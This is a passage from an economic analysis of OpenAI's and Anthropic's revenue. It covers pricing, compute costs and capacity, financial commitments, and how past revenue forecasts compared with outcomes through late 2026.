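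PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains the premium by the cost of a finished task. In July, a million output tokens cost $25 from Opus 4.8 and $4.25 from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but a cheap model that fails often can cost more in the end. If each attempt is independent, the expected cost of one success is:

cost per success = (tokens per attempt + checking per attempt) ÷ chance of success

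Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, a premium model costs $5 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and checking each attempt takes $10 of an employee's time. Each success then costs $22 with the cheap model and about $17 with the premium one. If software could check the results for free, each success would cost $2 with the cheap model and about $5.56 with the premium one. The need for human checking, which weakens the Jevons argument, helps labs maintain the prices of their best models. Better automatic checking would make demand for AI more elastic and also make cheap models more attractive.

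Coding is a partial exception to this reasoning. Automated tests can check much of the work, yet customers still pay Anthropic's premium, perhaps because tests miss many of the mistakes that matter. Demirer and colleagues also found that new Claude Sonnet models in 2025 took usage mainly from older Sonnet models and hardly affected other companies' models, so some customers evidently wanted Claude specifically.

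The premium may be starting to weaken. Frontier models' share of usage on Ramp fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. At the time, Kharazian thought Anthropic probably had some power to set prices but was losing its advantage. Frontier models' share of spending later recovered slightly, to 69.5 percent in October.

The heaviest spenders will largely decide how long the premium lasts. The top 1 percent of businesses on Ramp account for 80 percent of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 a month per employee, compared with $16 for the median business overall. Kharazian told Phillips in late November that the most advanced businesses were slowing their spending the most, although his October data show the top 1 percent spending 9 percent more than in September.

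The newest customers may be less willing to pay extra. Customer service teams accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 percent in June, and Kharazian expects them to rely on cheaper, faster models. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, similarly predicts that customers who get little value from AI will choose open-weight models, while those who get a lot will stay with premium ones. In its model, a lab does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Luna.

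A third large seller would put more pressure on prices. In October, 6.3 percent of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, up from 4.1 percent a month earlier. In the earlier Cournot example for Amodei's argument, going from two equal sellers to three lowers the price by about a quarter, from $17.33 to $13.25.

### Who else takes a share

Customers' spending on AI also passes through other companies, and the share the labs keep is one of the two unknowns in Peterson's spending test. The cloud marketplaces' 16 percent fee costs Anthropic about 8 cents per dollar of its total sales. Peterson notes that OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

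Application companies can take a much larger share. They deal directly with the customer and can often change the model behind their product without the customer noticing. A lab that wants this share has to sell its own applications, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

The companies that supply computing power take the largest share. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from about 200 percent a year earlier, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The table applies these figures to $100 of customer spending, assuming for illustration that an application company keeps $40.

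| How the customer buys | Application company | Cloud marketplace fee | Compute and infrastructure | Left for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the lab | $0 | $0 | $55 | $45 |
| Through a cloud marketplace | $0 | $16 | $55 | $29 |
| Through an application company that buys from a marketplace | $40 | $9.60 | $33 | $17.40 |

The amount in the last column has to cover the lab's staff and all its other costs. The lab's suppliers are in a stronger position than the lab is. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins and high barriers to entry. The price of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell. If that continues, the labs will need more revenue to earn the profits implied by their share prices.

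Some customers could avoid paying a lab by running an open-weight model on their own or rented computers, perhaps after training it further on their own data. This saves money only at high volume. If a server costs $20,000 a month and can handle the load, it is cheaper than a lab charging $1 per million tokens once the customer uses more than 20 billion tokens a month. The threshold rises to 200 billion if another company hosts the same open-weight model for 10 cents per million. Cheap hosting therefore removes much of the reason for customers to run their own models, except where they need to keep their data in-house.

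## Whether customers or computing capacity hold revenue back

A lab's revenue can stop growing because customers don't want to buy more or because the lab doesn't have enough computing capacity to serve them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it had too little capacity, and might not have the revenue to pay for its capacity if it had too much.

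In any month, metered revenue is:

revenue = price × the smaller of (tokens customers want at that price, tokens the lab can serve)

Suppose a lab charges $2 per million tokens and can serve 100 trillion tokens a month. If customers want 130 trillion, the lab earns $200 million, and a new data center could add up to $60 million. If customers want only 80 trillion, the lab earns $160 million, and a new data center would add costs but no revenue. A forecaster needs to know which case applies because a shortage of computing capacity ends once enough data centers are built, while weak demand could persist indefinitely.

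### How to tell the two apart

| Sign | If customers are holding back | If capacity is short |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given model | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Usage limits | Loosen | Tighten |
| Idle computers | Many | Few |
| Discounts | Grow | Shrink |
| Customers waiting for access | None | A queue |
| Price the lab pays for extra computing | Falls | Rises |

Token prices can be misleading because they also fall when computing gets more efficient. They roughly halved during 2026, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30 percent by May. Both can happen if each chip produces many more tokens than before.

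Usage limits are better evidence of a computing shortage when they apply to customers who pay by the token, since the lab loses revenue by turning them away. A lab may limit heavy users of a flat-price subscription even when it has computers to spare, because their extra use earns it nothing. A lab may also offer discounts for reasons other than spare capacity. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers lower token prices to businesses that sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make its revenue more predictable, which would be worth a discount even if every computer were busy.

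Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has more computers than its customers need, because the lab can give the spare ones to its researchers. The price a lab pays for computing at short notice is probably the best public sign of a shortage. A lab wouldn't pay extra for more machines if it had enough, though it might want them for research rather than for customers.

### What holds customers back

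Companies have to fit AI into software built for people. Amodei told Patel that a customer may need to change its security permissions, or rewrite an old program that runs checks before a release. The model can rewrite the program, but someone has to instruct it to do so.

An agent can sometimes avoid this work by using software on screen as an employee would. In February, Amodei said that models were not yet reliable enough at this, and that this was one of the things blocking wider use. Their score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months. A model with a 70 percent chance of completing each such task would finish a job made up of five of them only 17 percent of the time. At 95 percent per task, it would finish the job 77 percent of the time. Demand may therefore stay low while models improve, then rise quickly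 once they are reliable enough. Models have improved a lot since February, so unreliability probably limits their use less now.

Even a reliable model brings in little revenue until customers reorganize their work around it, as factory owners had to do with electricity. Reorganizing takes managers' time, which costs just as much when token prices fall.

The time people have to check AI output also limits how much of it customers buy. Suppose a law firm has ten partners who can each review four AI-drafted contracts a day. It will pay for at most 40 drafts a day, even if the token price halves. Novo Nordisk's trial reports fit this pattern. So does the finding that AI raised programmers' activity far more than the number of software releases, though other bottlenecks could also explain that gap. Software that checks results automatically would relax this limit.

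Some mistakes cost more than the work is worth. An employer gains from handing over a task only if:

saving per task > chance of a serious error × cost of that error

An agent that saves $20 on each insurance claim and makes a serious error on 1 percent of them is worth using when an error costs $1,000, because the expected loss is $10 per claim. If an error costs $5,000, the expected loss rises to $50, which is more than the agent saves.

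The customer, not the lab, usually pays for an AI system's mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The next year a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from its chatbot. Today's models make fewer mistakes than those systems did, but companies trust them with more valuable work.

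Customers may reject a model over security concerns even if it performs well. Samsung banned staff from using chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for its weak third quarter. A bank or hospital that can't let a supplier keep copies of its records can't buy a model that requires data retention.

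Procurement slows the first purchase at large companies, but a strong enough product can evidently shorten the delay. Amodei said that many large companies were taking shortcuts through the process for Claude Code, which they had not done for Anthropic's ordinary API.

Annual budgets limit purchases later in the year, especially when the bill depends on usage. Suppose a company budgets $12 million a year for tokens, spends $500,000 in January and then increases its use by 25 percent a month. The money runs out in September, and managers must find more or restrict use until January. Exhausted budgets could help explain the slowdown that Kharazian saw among the most advanced businesses in November. If so, labs' revenue should jump early in the new year, when companies' budgets renew. If revenue doesn't jump, customers have probably decided that they are spending enough.

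Regulation and public distrust can restrict both what customers buy and what labs sell. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 nonprofits in California asked a court to bar five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems. A ruling in their favor would seriously weaken forecasts that depend on better models. So far the effect on revenue seems small, since Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. Damodaran expects rules that protect jobs, and these could have a larger effect because they would apply to the work that the biggest forecasts rely on.

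### What the labs spend to win more use

Labs increasingly pay for some of the work of fitting AI into their customers' businesses, according to Peterson. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The engineers will work with customers to build systems that use Anthropic's models. In May both leading labs also announced companies that sell such services. OpenAI has majority control of the OpenAI Deployment Company, and Anthropic set up its venture with investors including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs.

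The training costs only $10,000 per engineer. If each engineer led customers to use an extra $500,000 of tokens a year, Anthropic's revenue would rise by $5 billion, or about 6 percent of its October run rate. That would be an excellent return on the training, but only a small part of the growth in the forecasts. Somebody would also have to pay the engineers' salaries.

This spending is evidence that demand limits revenue, because a lab that expected to have no spare computing capacity for years would have little reason to help customers use more AI. But training engineers and finishing projects takes time, so Anthropic could be spending now to fill data centers that will open in 2028.

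### How fast capacity grows

The industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

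Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026. OpenAI expected its total to reach the low double digits in 2027. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates from Anthropic's announced deals that the company's capacity would grow from about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. The firm warns that the timing could be imprecise.

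Anthropic grew faster in early 2026 than its suppliers could match. In the spring it agreed to rent all of one data center, Colossus 1, and part of another from the rival lab xAI, now part of SpaceX. It would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. By October its deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main suppliers, may put their own AI products first when computing is scarce.

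A lab can also serve more customers by taking computers away from its researchers. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers. That half supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The table extends his example to other levels of demand and counts only computing costs.

| Revenue customers would provide | Computing used to serve them | Computing left for research | Profit |
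|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

The lab in the last row earns 40 percent more than planned without adding computers, but it has less computing capacity left to develop its next model. A capacity shortage may therefore slow research before it limits revenue.

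Anthropic seems to have plenty of room for such a shift. Kahn reports that it spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. That was between a fifth and just over a quarter of its computing bill, depending on which reported total is right.

In the long run, the labs' growth depends on how many chips the world makes. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment in AI data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and doubts that this is feasible unless AI greatly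 speeds up economic growth.

### Revenue per gigawatt

Peterson uses revenue per gigawatt to estimate how much OpenAI's planned data centers could earn. The company reported a run rate above $20 billion and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, or roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt. He then adds the capacity planned for eight sites in the United States and the United Arab Emirates by the end of 2028:

1.9 gigawatts in 2025 − 0.21 already at these sites + 7.95 planned there = 9.64 gigawatts

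9.64 × $10.5 billion ≈ $100 billion a year

At the 2025 ratio of revenue to computing capacity, $1 trillion of revenue would take about 95 gigawatts. The $100 billion figure leaves out any growth at OpenAI's other sites, so the company may well have more capacity than that figure assumes. But its 2030 revenue target is $350 billion, which would take 33 gigawatts at the same ratio.

OpenAI's accounts give a similar ratio when revenue is divided by average capacity. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's recognized revenue for 2025 at $13.07 billion. The average of its capacity at the start and end of that year was 1.25 gigawatts, so it earned about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. Dividing by December's capacity gives only $6.9 billion per gigawatt, because OpenAI had far less capacity for most of the year.

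Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt has risen quickly. It ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion and an estimated 1.4 gigawatts. Dividing its October run rate by the 5 to 6 gigawatts forecast for the end of 2026 gives more than twice as much per gigawatt. Forlini reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of computing. Amodei puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so at that ratio each gigawatt would bring in $21 billion to $31 billion a year, a still higher figure.

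| Basis | Revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts needed for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $6.4 billion | 156 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.5 billion | 95 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 run rate and forecast capacity | $14–16 billion | 62–74 |
| Anthropic, from its spending in the second quarter of 2026 | $21–31 billion | 32–48 |

The Anthropic figures are rough, and they somewhat overstate the company's revenue per gigawatt because cloud providers run some of its models on computers that these capacity estimates leave out. But the figures still show that earning a trillion dollars doesn't physically require 95 gigawatts.

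The ratio rises when chips and models produce more tokens from the same electricity, when computers spend less time idle, or when a lab moves them from research to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI got about a third more computing power from each gigawatt in 2025 than in 2024. The ratio falls when token prices fall or when a lab uses more of its computers to serve free users. Free use lowers the ratio far more for OpenAI than for Anthropic, since most of OpenAI's billion-plus users have free accounts.

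Building 95 gigawatts by the end of 2030 looks possible. If the forecasts are right, the two labs will have 10 to 12 gigawatts between them at the end of 2026, so their capacity would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year, well below its recent pace. Cost is a bigger obstacle. At Amodei's cost per gigawatt, 95 gigawatts would cost $950 billion to $1.4 trillion a year, at least as much as the revenue that capacity would bring in. The labs therefore need more revenue per gigawatt than OpenAI had in 2025, and whether they get it depends partly on what customers will pay.

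### The evidence from late 2026

Weak demand is a more likely explanation than limited computing capacity for OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November. GPT-6.2 was poorly received, and Landymore relays a report that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI had also made deep price cuts on one of its cheaper models earlier in the year, which a lab with customers waiting for access would have less reason to do. Exhausted budgets may have contributed, but Anthropic's run rate rose 14 percent in October, so businesses in general had not run out of money for AI.

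Anthropic's third quarter is harder to interpret, but the best public evidence suggests that the company was short of computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts. That equals 29 percent of its revenue for the quarter. The company told investors that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts, and Nolan reports that this spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit to a loss.

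Yet Anthropic's revenue growth fell sharply in the same quarter, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. Mowshowitz thinks weak customer demand was the main reason growth slowed. He writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that business may be slower in summer. Anthropic could have been short of computing for research while customer demand was also weak. The October rebound could have come from newly rented computers or from customers liking Anthropic's newer models better, so it doesn't show which had been holding revenue back.

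The evidence for a shortage of computing capacity is stronger in the first half of the year, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a quarter, chip rents rose and Anthropic rented a data center from its rival xAI. Between spring and autumn, the main limit on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue seems to have shifted at least partly from computing capacity to customer demand. One lab can still be short of capacity while another has too much, because OpenAI's spare computers don't help a business that wants Claude unless OpenAI rents them to Anthropic, as xAI did.

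### The cost of ordering too much or too little

Labs have to order most of their computing capacity one or two years before they can use it, so they risk ordering more than they can pay for. Amodei illustrated this risk to Patel with Anthropic's own growth. If its revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion in two years, by late 2027. A lab that expected this could order $1 trillion a year of computing. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach just $250 billion. Amodei said nothing could save a lab with that order from bankruptcy, even if its revenue reached $800 billion.

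A delay in revenue costs a lab more if it planned for faster growth. If revenue arrives a year late, a lab that planned for tenfold growth in a year has a tenth of the money it expected, while one that planned for revenue to double has half.

Anthropic therefore bases its plans on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. If its estimates are sound, demand will usually exceed the plan, and the company will have to buy extra computing at short notice or turn customers away. Some of the premium it paid in the third quarter resulted from this cautious planning.

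Even so, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion in early November and $900.9 billion a week later, mostly for computing. Published totals differ because some leave out leases or come from earlier filings. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although the money is due only as they deliver it. Peterson cites a report on an earlier total of $518 billion, about 80 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use.

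Some contracts are more flexible. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their original agreement with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also take the computers back when Anthropic needs them most.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return, and many can leave at any time. Kahn reports that as of June they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly as much as Anthropic earned that quarter.

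Anthropic's payments for computing are spread over almost two decades, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. If revenue grows at its average pace from July to October, Anthropic will earn about $114 billion in those twelve months, and the payments will take 62 percent of it, compared with the 55 percent that computing took in the first half of 2026. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average $117 billion a year. For computing to take 55 percent of revenue again, Anthropic would need to earn $213 billion a year, which is close to its own forecast for 2028. Anthropic could therefore cover its existing orders with far less than a trillion dollars of revenue in 2030, but those orders won't supply enough computing to earn a trillion dollars unless revenue per gigawatt rises a lot.

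Anthropic could probably survive a long pause in growth. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030 and a quarter of that went on costs other than computing, it would fall about $193 billion short of its commitments for that period. It had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and Landymore reports that it raised another $81 billion in November's share sale. Together these would narrowly cover the shortfall, but about $450 billion of commitments would still fall due after 2030. A fall in revenue, or large new orders placed before the pause became obvious, would be much more dangerous.

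OpenAI has less room for error. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about the same as its current run rate. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover this year's rate of cash burn for a little under three years.

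## How past forecasts compared with actual revenue

Several forecasters who expected AI to become far more capable also predicted its revenue. So far, their revenue forecasts have been about as accurate as company forecasts and trend extrapolations, and more accurate on some measures. A worse record than other forecasters' would have counted against Amodei's argument that a "country of geniuses" would lead to trillions of dollars in revenue. But the record is short, and neither of the two best-known forecasts derived revenue from capability.

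The first forecast comes from *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The second comes from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever lab is in the lead. Dean (2025) worked out OpenBrain's revenue in a supplement, *Compute Forecast*.

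The table compares these with company plans, trend lines and one forecast that weighed many kinds of evidence, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025). One trend line comes from *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the organization behind AI 2027. Another extends the early revenue figures that Epoch AI collected.

The ratio is the forecast divided by the outcome, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. If run rates stay at their last reported levels through December, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion and OpenAI's about $35 billion.

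| Method | Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | One company at a $100 billion run rate by mid-2026 | About $55 billion (Anthropic) | 1.8 |
| Capability | Dean | April 2025 | Leading lab earns $14 billion in 2025 | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Capability | Dean | April 2025 | Leading lab earns $45 billion in 2026 | About $53 billion (Anthropic) | 0.85 |
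| Company plan | OpenAI | Early 2025 | $12.7 billion in 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.97 |
| Company plan | Anthropic | Early 2025 | $34.5 billion in 2027 | About $53 billion in 2026 | 0.65 or less |
| Company plan | Amodei | Late 2025 | Anthropic earns $20–50 billion in 2026 | About $53 billion | 0.4–0.9 |
| Company plan | OpenAI | 2026 | Run rate of about $62 billion at the end of November | $50 billion | 1.25 |
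| Trend | Epoch AI's early data, extended | Early 2025 | Two labs at $86 billion in September 2026 | $121 billion | 0.7 |
| Trend | Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Anthropic at $43 billion in August 2026 | About $67 billion | 0.65 |
| Trend | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Revenue grows 4.1× a year | 4.4× in ten months | 0.75 |
| Mixed evidence | FutureSearch | May 2025 | OpenAI at $39 billion by mid-2027 | $50 billion by September 2026 | 0.8 or less |

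Most of these forecasts were too low, and the largest underestimates were of Anthropic's revenue. It is fairest to compare forecasts made at about the same time. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic hoped for revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, and FutureSearch expected OpenAI to reach $39 billion by the middle of that year. Dean was the closest of the three, expecting the leading lab to earn $45 billion one year earlier. However, he assumed for illustration that the leader would be OpenAI, and his figure was about 30 percent too high for OpenAI.

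### How the capability forecasts arrived at revenue

Aschenbrenner based his essay's revenue forecast on OpenAI's sales, which had doubled from a run rate of $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He assumed that AI revenue would keep doubling every six months, reaching $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion at one large technology company by mid-2026. Another year at that rate would give $400 billion by mid-2027.

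He considered demand by asking whether a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paid subscribers might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. The add-on would need to save an average worker only a few hours a month to justify its price, and he expected models to be good enough to save that much time within a couple of years.

The trend he started from turned out to be better than the forecast he drew from it.

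| Date | $2 billion doubling every six months | Leading lab's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $8 billion | About $7 billion (OpenAI) |
| August 2025 | $16 billion | $13 billion (OpenAI) |
| February 2026 | $32 billion | About $25 billion (OpenAI) |
| August 2026 | $64 billion | About $67 billion (Anthropic) |

The first actual figure comes from FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) and the third from the newsletter *Supersonic Tsunami*. Strict doubling never overestimated revenue by more than about 30 percent. Aschenbrenner overshot because he rounded up twice, first from $8 billion to $10 billion and then from about $80 billion to $100 billion. His starting point was already slightly out of date when the essay appeared. Within days, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* that OpenAI was growing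 a little faster than his trend.

*How did Leopold do* (2026), a review in which Claude did most of the checking, called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss" because the highest figure it found in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with three months still to go. By the end of June, OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of roughly $90 billion. Aschenbrenner's forecast was 80 percent too high for one company and about 10 percent too high for the two labs combined. He had in mind companies like Microsoft and Google, so even scoring him on Anthropic is somewhat generous.

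Dean also started from revenue. OpenAI had earned $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and he assumed its growth rate would slow gradually, with revenue reaching $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. He expected only a gentle slowdown because he thought more capable agents would attract customers willing to pay high prices for a "drop-in remote worker".

AI 2027 gives inconsistent revenue figures for 2026. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in the scenario but $45 billion in the supplement, and Dean elsewhere gives a run rate of $50 billion at the end of the year. For a company that triples its revenue each year, that run rate implies about $30 billion of revenue for the year, which is closer to the scenario's figure than the supplement's. The lower figures happen to match OpenAI's almost exactly, while the supplement's is closer to Anthropic's. Because OpenBrain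 can be either lab, the forecast can look right by matching either one.

The $140 billion forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet, but it no longer looks extreme. If Anthropic keeps growing at its average pace from July to October, its revenue that year will be about $150 billion, and Goldman Sachs expects $136 billion.

### The demand sketch behind AI 2027

FutureSearch tried to show which customers would generate the revenue projected in AI 2027. It described how OpenAI could reach a run rate of about $99 billion by June 2027, although its three revenue categories add up to $94.5 billion.

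| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Business assistants | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion |

The agents would work as personal assistants, customer service representatives, analysts, software engineers and researchers. OpenAI had talked about charging $2,000 a month for simple agents, $10,000 for software developers and $20,000 for "PhD-level" researchers.

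This was a scenario, and FutureSearch's forecast of the most likely outcome was much lower. Its median forecast was $3.7 billion in revenue from agents by mid-2027, with no AI software engineers. It gave an 80 percent chance that OpenAI's total run rate would be between $11 billion and $70 billion. At the low end of that range, revenue would peak in 2026 and then decline.

The median forecast was wrong about coding. The scenario was right that agents would drive growth, but wrong about how customers would pay and which company they would pay. FutureSearch had considered API revenue and rejected it as a major source of growth, but businesses bought agents mainly by the token, and Anthropic made most of the early gains. Aschenbrenner's Office example was wrong in a similar way, since a standard ChatGPT business seat costs $20 a month and the heaviest spending comes from programmers' metered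 use. These forecasters predicted total revenue more accurately than its sources, which suggests that some of their accuracy was luck.

FutureSearch now expects OpenAI to reach $95 billion by mid-2027. That is almost exactly the total in its old scenario, and well above the range it considered likely in May 2025. The new forecast assumes $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026, according to a longer explanation by FutureSearch, but OpenAI's run rate was still near $50 billion a month before that date.

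### What the companies themselves expected

Anthropic's forecasts were far too low, even though a lab that is raising money has a reason to forecast high. It will probably earn more in 2026 than the $34.5 billion it projected for 2027. *Supersonic Tsunami* reports that Anthropic later projected up to $70 billion for 2028. Its run rate passed that figure in autumn 2026, and it now reportedly expects $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Only weeks before 2026 began, Amodei forecast revenue of $20 billion to $50 billion for the year. That range was extremely wide for such a late forecast, yet revenue will probably be just above it.

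OpenAI's plan for 2025 was very accurate. It expected $12.7 billion in revenue and booked $13.07 billion, a figure given in *What happens if OpenAI dies*. But late that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was too optimistic. TMTPost's *AI Spending Boom Shows No Signs of Slowing, Barclays Says* reports that he told investors to expect about 15 percent more than the mid-year forecast, which would be about $14.6 billion if that forecast was still $12.7 billion. He also said in public that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion a year, according to Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*. This was true of the run rate, which passed $20 billion by the end of the year, but recognized revenue was only slightly above $13 billion.

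OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 rose from $60 billion in mid-2025 to about $90 billion that autumn, when Ma reported that Altman had publicly hinted at $100 billion. The latest figure, which is unverified, is $105 billion. An unbiased forecaster should revise downward about as often as upward, so repeated increases suggest that the early plans were too cautious. They could also mean that OpenAI raised its targets as it needed more money. The shortfall in autumn 2026 was the first clear sign that sales had fallen behind its plans.

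In 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of roughly $100 billion to $125 billion for 2029. To reach $125 billion, OpenAI would have to grow its current run rate about 2.5-fold in three years, which is slower than its past growth.

### Trend lines

In early 2025, Epoch AI published the revenue reports it had collected for OpenAI and Anthropic and fitted exponential curves to them. Extending those curves shows what a simple trend line would have predicted, though Epoch AI wasn't making a forecast.

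OpenAI's run rate rose from $1 billion in August 2023 to $4 billion in September 2024, or 3.8-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached $61 billion by the end of September 2026, about a fifth more than the actual figure. Anthropic's run rate rose from $100 million in October 2023 to $1.4 billion in March 2025, or 6.3-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached $24 billion by the same date, a third of the actual $71 billion.

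The two errors partly cancel, leaving the combined forecast about 30 percent too low. If the growth rate were wrong by the same amount each year for four years, the final figure would be off by a factor of about two, so with a forecast of $1 trillion, actual revenue could be anywhere from $500 billion to $2 trillion. The error in the next forecast could easily be larger.

Trend lines based on newer data were not much more accurate. Epoch AI's early 2026 trend line for Anthropic's revenue was about a third too low by August. A forecast that 2025 would repeat 2024's growth would have put the two labs' revenue at $20 billion at the start of 2026, when it was $30 billion.

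### The sceptics' record

Few prominent sceptics gave revenue figures, so their accuracy is hard to judge. In June 2024 Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of equity research, guessed that investors' enthusiasm might fade if important uses for AI didn't become more apparent within 12 to 18 months. Coding agents appeared within that time. This didn't contradict his statement, which was conditional, but it did weaken the reason for his concern. Goldman Sachs now publishes one of the highest forecasts for Anthropic.

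*Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025) argued that $140 billion in revenue in 2027 was implausible, partly because OpenAI itself didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. It also noted that FutureSearch had put ChatGPT's paid subscribers at 27 million in April 2025, when the actual number was 20 million. Because the forecast was too high in the only period anyone could check, it seemed likely to be too high in later periods as well.

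That was reasonable but turned out to be a poor guide, because most of the growth didn't come from subscriptions. The author was right to doubt that OpenAI would dominate the market, as Anthropic's rise confirmed. FutureSearch's scenario seemed to need OpenAI to have a near-monopoly on agents, but the author pointed out that OpenAI had no large technical lead and that selling to big companies is unlike signing up consumers. However, the author seems to have underestimated how large the market would be.

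In the discussion below the post, the author also predicted that OpenAI would never again raise as much money as it just had. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts the company's total funding at $178 billion, most of which it has raised since then. The broader prediction, that spending on AI research will collapse before it pays off, has not yet been proved right or wrong.

Many sceptics were writing about profit, so revenue growth alone doesn't show whether they were right. *What happens if OpenAI dies*, for example, emphasizes that OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025. The labs' growth also doesn't disprove Cahn's estimates of the revenue needed to pay for data centers, because he was measuring the gap between needed and actual revenue and didn't predict that sales would stall.

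### Revenue and the automation of coding

The AI Futures Project has used revenue to estimate when AI will be able to do most human work. Its calculation assumes that AI companies will earn most of the world's income once their models can do most of the world's work. In December 2025 it estimated that frontier AI revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

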